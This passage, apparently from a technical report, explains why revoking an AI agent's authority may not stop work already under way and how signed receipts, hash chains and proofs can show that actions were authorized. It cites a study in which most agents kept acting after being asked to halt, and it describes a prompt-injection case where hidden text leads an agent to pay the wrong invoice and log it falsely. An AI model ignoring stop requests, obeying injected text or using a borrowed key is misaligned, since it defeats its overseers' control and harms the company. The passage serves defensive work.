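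The Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to pass tasks to one another, also does not guarantee that cancelling a task will stop it. Zhu and Wang describe cancellation in version 1.0 as an attempt. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel command, tells developers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but an agent that sends no updates may still be working. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for that company's cancel command, describes cancellation as cooperative and warns that the agent may already have finished.

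The protocols' limited guarantees are reasonable, since no protocol can recall money that a bank has already sent. But people and software may wrongly treat the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped. Agent frameworks can encourage this mistake. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested widely used frameworks and found that a tool's action could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

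Asking the model itself to stop is even less reliable. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports 120 trials in which agents were asked to halt mid-task. They stopped in 28. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, but the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100. The agents took 195 further actions after the request. When the surrounding software checked for the same request and ended the run, all 120 trials stopped with no further actions.

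The low rate may be a result of training against prompt injection rather than disobedience. The software found the request by scanning the results that tools returned, and developers train models to distrust instructions that appear there. A stop enforced outside the model avoids this conflict, but it covers only the program it surrounds, so it would not remove the order from the payment service's queue.

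### After every server has applied the revocation

Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, stores them on servers called brokers. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused a request to store a message just after Kafka had authorized it, then deleted the permission that allowed it. Once every broker had applied the deletion, he released the request. Kafka stored the message in all 10 trials because the request had already passed the permission check.

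Santos-Grueiro found similar gaps in two other systems. Kubernetes, which manages programs running in containers, saved an object in all 30 trials even though the requester had lost permission after the check. NATS, another messaging system, could report no stored or pending messages while a program was still working on one it had already received. The program's output appeared afterwards in all 30 trials. Because Santos-Grueiro deliberately paused the work at the worst moment, these results show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often they matter in ordinary use.

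He traces them to a mistake about where authorization ends. The "effect frontier" is the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect. For a Kafka message, this is when a broker adds the message to its log. For invoice 2207, it might be when the bank commits the transfer. If a system enforces a revocation only at an earlier check, it won't stop requests that have passed that check but not yet reached the frontier.

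Two of the repairs differ in how they handle earlier requests. The Kafka repair blocks new requests under the revoked permission and reports the revocation as successful only after the earlier ones have finished. The Kubernetes repair checks permission again just before saving. In the tests, neither system produced a forbidden effect after reporting success, and legitimate work still finished. In the damaged-goods case, the company would want the Kubernetes approach, because the Kafka approach could let the $4,200 go out before correctly reporting that the grant can have no further effect.

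### Retiring a grant across several services

An agent's work usually involves several services, each of which can see only its own part. Zhu and Wang's method combines their evidence. In the invoice case, it would work like this:

1. **Retire the authority at its root.** The company's register of grants marks the employee's grant as retired, so nobody can issue a new token or delegate a new task under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages still travelling between them.
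2. **Find the dependent work.** The system lists the tasks, orders, credentials and reservations that rely on the retired grant.
3. **Place a barrier at each service.** From then on, the service refuses any action under that grant. The barrier has to be at the service's last decision, so the payment service must check the order again when it takes it from the queue.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has its own number and must have exactly one recorded outcome, which is that the receiver accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
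5. **Collect signed reports.** Each service lists what it accepted before its barrier, what is still open and what it can't determine.
6. **Combine the reports.** The system returns "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell". (Zhu and Wang's terms are quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate.)

Step 4 is necessary because every service can truthfully report that it has no work left while some work remains. The payment agent's server may report an empty outbox just after sending an order, and the payment service an empty inbox just before receiving it. Let $T$ be the set of messages fixed in step 1, $S$ the set that services report having sent, and $A$ the set with a recorded outcome. The method requires

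$$S = T = A.$$

The system compares individual messages, not totals, so an unexpected message can't make up for a missing one.

The register and the barriers don't take effect at the same moment. Suppose the company retires the grant at 14:00:00 and the payment service installs its barrier five seconds later. If the service commits to an order at 14:00:03, that payment goes ahead, and the service must issue a receipt showing that the commitment came before the barrier. The service determines this from the sequence of events in its own log, so its clock needn't agree with the register's.

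The final verdict can then still be "stopped" even though the supplier has the money, because "stopped" means that the grant can cause no further payments at the services covered. The employee also has to read the receipts to find out whether this payment went out.

The system returns "not stopped" if it detects any live work, even when other reports are missing. If it detects none but some evidence is missing or contradictory, it returns "cannot tell". Waiting longer alone never changes that result to "stopped".

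If the supplier's system can neither list nor block pending work, the company can't tell whether it holds a delayed request that will confirm the purchase. A checker that returned "stopped" would sometimes be wrong, so Zhu and Wang require it to return "cannot tell". An agent that has used even one such service may therefore never get a better verdict. Managers would probably be tempted to treat "cannot tell" as "stopped", which the method forbids.

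### How much 17 test cases show

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and tested it on 17 cases. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping an action that a program has already scheduled. Cancellation alone failed to stop the action in both cases, and retiring the grant without a barrier failed in the one case tested. When they retired the grant and also used a barrier, the service refused the action in both cases. This is good evidence that the barrier made the difference, since the action and its timing were the same.

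The system gave the expected result in all 17 cases, and a separately written checker agreed. The checker also rejected all 44 altered versions of the recorded histories. The alterations included moving a message to after the grant's retirement, and the hashes were recalculated so that the files looked intact.

These results provide very little evidence about deployed systems. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and defined the correct answers, so a program that follows its own specification should get all 17 right. The tests contacted no outside service, and the simulated payments were records in a local file. Even if the cases were a random sample of real shutdowns, 17 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. The altered histories test only the kinds of tampering that Zhu and Wang thought of.

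There is also a proof that the method never wrongly returns "stopped", but it relies on nine assumptions. The hardest to meet is probably that the company has listed every service and route through which the grant could take effect. If the payment agent has copied the finance director's key from the shared folder, retiring the employee's grant won't affect payments made with that key.

### Cutting off an agent that someone else still needs

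Revoking too much can also cause harm. Suppose the invoice agent and an expenses agent both delegate work to the payment agent, which uses a currency agent for foreign bills. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation and shuts down everything below it, the payment and currency agents stop too, and staff are no longer reimbursed for their expenses.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe a way to revoke a single delegation without stopping agents that still have authority from elsewhere. VERA treats agents as points in a graph and delegations as arrows between them. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company. If the company withdraws delegation $e$ from graph $G$, the agents that lose authority are

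$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which are the agents that a path reached before the withdrawal but not after it. Here the set is empty, because the path through the expenses agent still reaches both the payment agent and the currency agent.

Withdrawing two delegations together requires calculating their combined effect. If the company withdraws the expenses agent's delegation as well, no path remains and both agents should stop. A program that checked each withdrawal separately would find another path each time and stop neither agent. In simulations on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases on average.

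Liu and colleagues also replayed delegations recorded from 500 runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA kept the agent every time, while shutting down everything below the withdrawn delegation always stopped it. This follows almost directly from VERA's definition, and the 500 runs were 25 set-ups repeated 20 times each, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

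A search limited to the part of the graph that one organisation managed missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should also have affected another organisation's agents.

VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough. A payment that needs both the employee's and a manager's consent requires a different rule, because withdrawing either should stop it. VERA also leaves delivering revocations to other systems, such as the alerts services use to report disabled accounts.

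The payment agent may still act for the expenses agent, but its order for invoice 2207 came from the withdrawn delegation. Zhu and Wang would allow that order to continue only if another current grant covers exactly the same operation and the system records the switch to that grant before the payment. The expenses agent's grant presumably doesn't cover supplier invoices, so the order should stop while the payment agent keeps working. Without this rule, a shared agent could carry out withdrawn orders under somebody else's authority.

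### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

Suppose nobody reports the damage until the payment run has begun. The payment service sends the order to the bank at 15:00, and the connection fails before the bank answers. The employee revokes the grant a minute later. The company has to find out whether it has paid the supplier and whether it can safely send another order.

| What happened at the bank | If the company sends a new order | If the company only revokes the grant |
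|---|---|---|
| The bank paid | It pays twice | The payment stands |
| The order never arrived | It pays once | Nothing is paid |
| The bank is still holding the order | It pays twice if the bank releases both | The bank may still pay later |

Revocation only prevents new orders under the same grant. It doesn't show which row applies or change any of the outcomes in the last column. AID-Guard, the payment-checking system described earlier, blocks an order if the revocation comes before the system records the order as submitted. Tong and colleagues say that a later revocation doesn't cancel the order, so the system has to find out what happened to it.

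Careless revocation can make it harder to deal with work already started. If a payment agent has the only credential that can query the bank, revoking that credential leaves the company unable to find out what happened. The company should remove the agent's power to create payments but keep a separate component that can look up and cancel the original order.

A cancellation may reach the bank just as it is completing the payment. Tong and colleagues tested this in 30 trials with Stripe by sending overlapping requests to confirm and cancel a payment, and ran another 10 trials of recovery after a crash. None of these trials produced a duplicate payment.

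### What revocation cannot undo

If the supplier already has the $4,200, the company can ask for a refund. The refund is a new transaction with its own authorization, and the supplier may refuse or have gone out of business. Zhu and Wang exclude such remedies from their method, along with physical consequences and information already seen.

Disclosure is usually the harder loss to repair. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, the attacker lost access to the customers' systems but kept the records they had already exported. The customers could replace any passwords in those records, but they couldn't make their sales opportunities or support cases secret again.

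Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey that a stored result can survive the loss of access to its source. If the company removes the invoice agent's access to the contract archive after the agent has read it, the contract prices may remain in the agent's memory, in summaries it has written and in emails to suppliers. The company can look for copies on its own systems and delete them, but it has to rely on the suppliers to delete theirs.

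For some actions, a company can allow more time for revocation by delaying the last point at which the action can be prevented. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does this for databases. The payment service could also hold payments for an hour, and the mail system could hold an agent's messages to outsiders for ten minutes. Some urgent payments would be late, and a revocation would still have to reach the held item before its release. A delay is less useful for reading, because an agent usually needs a file's contents to continue its work. To protect those contents, the company has to limit which files the agent can open.

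## Proving that a particular action was authorized

If the $4,200 has already reached the supplier, revocation is too late, but the company may still have to show that somebody authorized the payment. Suppose its auditor asks about invoice 2207 six months later. The payment agent's process has ended, its certificate lasted an hour, and its access token expired the same afternoon. The company can answer only from what its systems recorded at the time of the payment.

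A bank, an auditor and a court would look for different things in those records. The bank wants to show that it checked the order as agreed with the company. The auditor wants to see that the payment stayed within limits set by someone entitled to set them. A court may have to decide who is responsible for a loss, and will ask whether anyone could have altered the evidence. According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented deployments reliably let a person trace every important action to whoever delegated it, confirm that it stayed within that delegation, and contest it afterwards.

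### Three links to prove

The company has to prove that the order came from the payment agent, that the order fell within the grant, and that the payment matched the order. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) treats these as separate properties because evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

| Link | What ordinary tokens and logs show | What they leave open |
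|---|---|---|
| The order came from the payment agent | The certificate or token named that agent, and the check passed | Whether somebody else was using the agent's key |
| The order fell within the grant | The token allowed `payments:create`, and the gateway answered yes | Which limits, supplier list and rules the gateway applied that day |
| The payment matched the order | The payment service recorded a success | Whether the bank received the same amount and account number |

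Much of the original evidence also disappears. With mutual TLS, the agent proves that it holds its key when it connects, but the service usually keeps only a log entry, which the auditor has to trust. A service could keep the agent's signed DPoP proof, but that proof doesn't cover the amount. The gateway's response, `{"decision": true}`, is of little use six months later if the supplier register has changed since.

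### Signed orders and signed receipts

If the agent signs the whole order, including the supplier, amount and invoice number, anyone with its public key can later verify that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact order. The company must also keep the old certificates, because SPIRE replaces the agent's key about every half hour. The signature helps with the first link and gives the auditor a record to compare with the bank statement. It doesn't show that the grant covered the order or that the payment was made.

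A receipt is a signed record of what a system decided or did, and its value depends mostly on who signs it. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime, which is the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, issues and signs exactly one receipt per call. If the model's output reports five search results and the receipt records three, the mismatch exposes the error. Comparing the output with the receipts also reveals calls that the model made up or left out. But whoever controls the runtime can sign false receipts.

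*CATP* (2026) describes receipts for authorization decisions. The software copies hashes of the policy and the action from the record it made when it enforced the decision, instead of recalculating them from the current policy file. An auditor can therefore check which rules applied in December even if the company rewrote them in March. The software must also save the record before it lets the action proceed. But the receipt can't independently prove that the host machine's record is accurate, including the order of events.

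Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to any arrangement in which the agent or its operator writes the evidence, and has the service that receives the call sign the receipt. If the company's bank adopted Figuera's protocol, called Sello, it would work like this:

1. The agent's access token includes the company's public encryption key. The token issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
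2. The bank carries out or refuses the order. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the answer.
3. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses countersign.
4. The company searches the log using a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipt.

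The agent and its operator can't forge these receipts because they don't have the bank's signing key. A thief who steals that key could put a false date in a receipt, so the company relies on the time the log added the receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes.

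The main weakness is that receipts can be missing. If an agent uses a service outside the scheme, the log doesn't record it. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would still be valid. A service could also collude with the agent's operator. Figuera admits that no service had adopted the protocol and that none yet had a reason to. Legal requirements to keep logs, or payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, might give services a reason to adopt it.

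Whether evidence is independent also depends on who is in the dispute. A receipt signed by the company's own payment service is good evidence against a misbehaving agent but much weaker evidence in a dispute between the company and its supplier. In the invoice case, the bank is the first outside witness.

### A log that reveals changes

A hash chain makes it harder to rewrite old records. For each record $r_i$, the log stores

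$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

so every value depends on all the records before it.

This small example replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic. The calculation starts from 0. For each record, it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount in the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose a faulty gateway lets through an $8,600 payment under a grant with a $5,000 limit. An administrator later changes the limit in the log to $9,000 to make the payment look authorized.

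| Record | Amount | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the grant | $5,000, later $9,000 | 15 | 27 |
| Payment sent | $8,600 | 729 | 813 |
| Bank's confirmation | $8,600 | 742 | 333 |

If the administrator edits only the first record, it no longer matches its stored value of 15. If the administrator recalculates the whole column, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the 742 can detect the change. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets the company store the latest hash outside the system. For example, the company could send it to the auditor every night, which would protect every record up to that night's message.

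The arithmetic above is too weak for real use because a limit of $8,988 also gives 15. The administrator could enter that figure without changing any later value. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find such a substitute.

*aiAuthZ* also lets a company erase the encrypted contents of old records without breaking the chain, which is useful when privacy law requires deletion. A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

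### A grant for one exact action

Receipts and logs can be perfectly accurate about a payment that should never have happened. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, instead make the evidence a condition of the action. Their example is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar:

1. A treasury request permits up to 10,000 USDC from one account to a pre-approved recipient, Alice. The agent proposes exactly 7,500, with a maximum fee of 25.
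2. A decision component checks the proposal against a root policy with a ceiling of 10,000 and an operational policy with a ceiling of 9,000. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any from the root policy. The component also requires valid evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account has enough money, and that the required people have approved.
3. It produces an "execution release contract", which records the policy versions and expiry time, along with hashes of the request, the proposal, the evidence and the reasoning. This contract doesn't yet give anyone power to pay.
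4. A separate component checks the contract and issues an execution grant for that one transfer.
5. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again, makes the transfer and marks the grant as used, all in one indivisible step.

Changing the recipient to Bob changes the proposal's hash, so the grant no longer works. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests were made with the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation ran at the same time as an attempt to use the grant, and no transfer followed a revocation. The transfers were simulated inside a single program. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work for a security company, claim only that their specification can run.

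This design is most useful for the second link. An auditor can rerun the decision from the saved inputs and check whether the action is still authorized. The researchers wrote a second program to do this, and during development the two programs classified an order with no target differently. Rerunning decisions can expose mistakes, but both programs share the code that standardises and hashes the inputs, so a fault there could go undetected.

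The rules are strict enough to be inconvenient, because the grant fails if any recorded circumstance changes. In the example, those circumstances include the account's balance, so on a busy account somebody else's payment could invalidate the grant a second before the agent uses it. The system would then have to decide again.

An execution release contract differs from an audit record because the system checks it before the action. If the company keeps the contract afterwards, it shows why the system was ready to allow the transfer. It doesn't show that anyone issued or used the grant, that the evidence was true, or that the money arrived.

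### Proving compliance without showing the policy

An auditor can normally read the company's policy, but the company may not want a bank or a supplier to see its spending limits. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández proposed using one for agent authorization in July 2026 and published the work in a journal in September.

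The inputs fall into two groups:

| The verifier sees | Only the prover knows |
|---|---|
| The agent's public identifier | The secret key and random number behind it |
| A hash of the request | The request |
| A hash of the circumstances | The circumstances |
| The policy's identifier and version | Private attributes, such as the agent's spending limit |
| A number that works once, and a time | |

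The proof shows that the prover knows private values for which

$$\text{Commit}(k,\rho)=\text{id}, \quad H_q(q)=h_q, \quad H_c(c)=h_c, \quad P(a,q,c)=1.$$

Here $k$ is the secret key, $\rho$ the random number, $q$ the request, $c$ the circumstances and $a$ the private attributes. $H_q$ and $H_c$ are hash functions, and the policy $P$ returns 1 if it allows the request. In words, the prover holds the key behind this identifier and knows a request and circumstances that match these hashes and comply with this policy.

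The bank has to read the order to pay it, so the company would have to send it too. The bank could then hash the order and compare the result with $h_q$. The limit and the other attributes would stay private.

The prototype implements only part of this. It proves knowledge of the agent's key, ties the proof to a hash of the agent's plan, and checks a fixed policy. It leaves out the circumstances and the policy's identifier, and relies on the gateway to reject reused proofs. The hash also weakens the secrecy a little, because an outsider who can guess the whole plan can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

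On a desktop computer, preparing the private inputs took 62 milliseconds on average, producing the proof took 352 milliseconds, and checking it took 309 milliseconds. The total is about 0.72 seconds per action, or 12 minutes for a thousand consecutive actions. These times include starting the software for each step, so a permanently running service should be faster. Proofs would take longer with a more complicated policy. Changing the policy requires rebuilding the circuit, the fixed set of equations behind the proof.

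Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain that the method does not establish the third link. The software creates the proof before the action, from a hash of the intended request, so the proof cannot show what happens later. The gateway could verify a proof for $4,200 and invoice 2207, and the agent could then pay $4,900 for invoice 2198. Circumstances may also change between the check and the payment. The researchers call this an open problem that needs separate evidence from the moment of execution, such as attestation or a receipt. A payment service could refuse any order whose hash differs from the one in the proof, but the auditor would then have to trust the payment service.

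A proof also shows only that an action complied with the policy as coded in the circuit, which may contain mistakes. If a programmer entered the $5,000 limit as $50,000, an order for $42,000 would still produce a valid proof.

### A genuine record of a false statement

Suppose the sentence hidden in the supplier's file has led to payment of the disputed invoice, 2198, and the invoice agent logs 2198 as the invoice that was due. The logging system signs the entry, adds it to the hash chain and sends the final hash to the auditor. The entry passes every check even though it is false, because the agent wrote it and nobody has altered it since.

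A signed record can be wrong about more than the agent's reasons. If a clerk wrongly records that the goods arrived in good condition, a signature preserves the mistake. Wu, Zhang and colleagues say that "valid" evidence in their own system has met the policy's requirements but may still be untrue.

A useful log separates what a system observed from what somebody claimed. The gateway can observe the amount in the order and the bank can observe the amount it paid, but neither can observe why the agent chose that invoice. Basu's receipts can disprove a claim about how many results a search returned, but no tool call produces a receipt that shows why the agent acted.

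The company can make the reason easier to investigate by keeping the exact files the agent read, or at least their hashes and a protected copy. An investigator can then open the supplier's file and find the white text. With only the agent's explanation, the investigator would have no reason to look for it.

### When a person approved the goal but not the step

Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny doing something. It works best when the person signed the exact thing in dispute, such as an order for invoice 2198 that named the amount and supplier.

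The employee asked the agents only to review the invoices and pay one that was due. A record of that request shows that the employee gave the agents a task and some authority, but not that the employee chose invoice 2198. A delegation token with the employee's name in the subject field doesn't show that either, because the authorization server put the name there before the invoice agent had read the files.

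In comments to NIST on agent security, summarized by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition asks for lasting logs, clear attribution and a distinction between human intent and agent execution. The record for invoice 2198 should therefore have separate entries for the employee's words, the limits the company applied, the agent's choice, and any later approval of the exact payment. The approval entry would be empty, and an auditor should be able to see that at once.

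A company may require employees to agree in advance to accept everything their agents do. That agreement might settle who bears the loss, but the company would still be wrong to record that the employee approved each step.

### What current law provides

The law usually assigns responsibility to a person or company without requiring proof that someone approved each step. Calling software an "agent" doesn't make it a legal agent like an employee or a broker. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents have no legal personhood and that it is difficult to hold a human founder liable for the agents' autonomous actions.

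The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is more definite about contracts. The United Nations trade law commission published it as a template, which has no force until a country enacts it. The parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Other law then determines who is liable.

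Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on a company's automated action if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If supplier 118 itself hid the sentence, it could hardly claim it didn't know the company wasn't expecting the action. But the company might struggle to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the action, because prompt injection is a well-known risk.

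*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, under which a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed each automated action. The paper also warns of "orphan" agents whose deployer has died, dissolved or never legally existed, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. Good logs could support or defeat those arguments.

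For the bank, the security procedure may be decisive. US states have adopted a common rule on payment orders. Under Arizona's version, the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order can bind the customer "whether or not authorized" if the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* has the same wording. Other provisions can change who finally bears the loss. Still, if the misled payment agent used the right credentials, the bank may need to prove very little about what the employee wanted.

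Companies can agree on some of these matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms they could use, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May working draft.

### Proof at every step, or ordinary logs

One argument for cryptographic proof at every step is that an attacker who controls an agent may also control its records. According to Figuera, most agent monitoring products collect those records from inside the agent's own process. Signing is fast, at well under a millisecond per signature in Figuera's tests, but a company can't do it retroactively. If a payment from December is disputed in June, the company can only use signatures made in December. NIST asks in its concept paper how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and a signed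 chain from grant to receipt would be the most complete answer.

A company that runs its own identity provider, gateway and payment service holds all their signing keys, so it could sign a false record to deceive a court. Signatures mainly protect the company against a misbehaving agent or a single dishonest administrator. An ordinary log can provide much of the same protection if the services write to it directly and neither the agents nor the payment administrators can edit it. A zero-knowledge proof adds little when the auditor is allowed to read the policy.

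To rely on signed evidence, the company also has to protect the keys, keep old certificates for years, and maintain software that can still check old formats. The incidents so far don't suggest that forged logs are the most urgent problem. Nobody disputed which agent had deleted the PocketOS database. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of what its model had done but had to find them among billions of runs, so faster searching would have helped it more than stronger signatures.

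Protected ordinary logs are probably enough for reading invoices. A payment justifies more evidence: the employee's signature on the exact order, the gateway's decision with the policy version and facts it used, and the bank's confirmation. The company can compare these three records automatically every night, which would expose an order for invoice 2207 that became a payment for invoice 2198 before an audit. Signed receipts are worth adding mainly when a request crosses to another organisation, because a supplier has no reason to trust the company's log.
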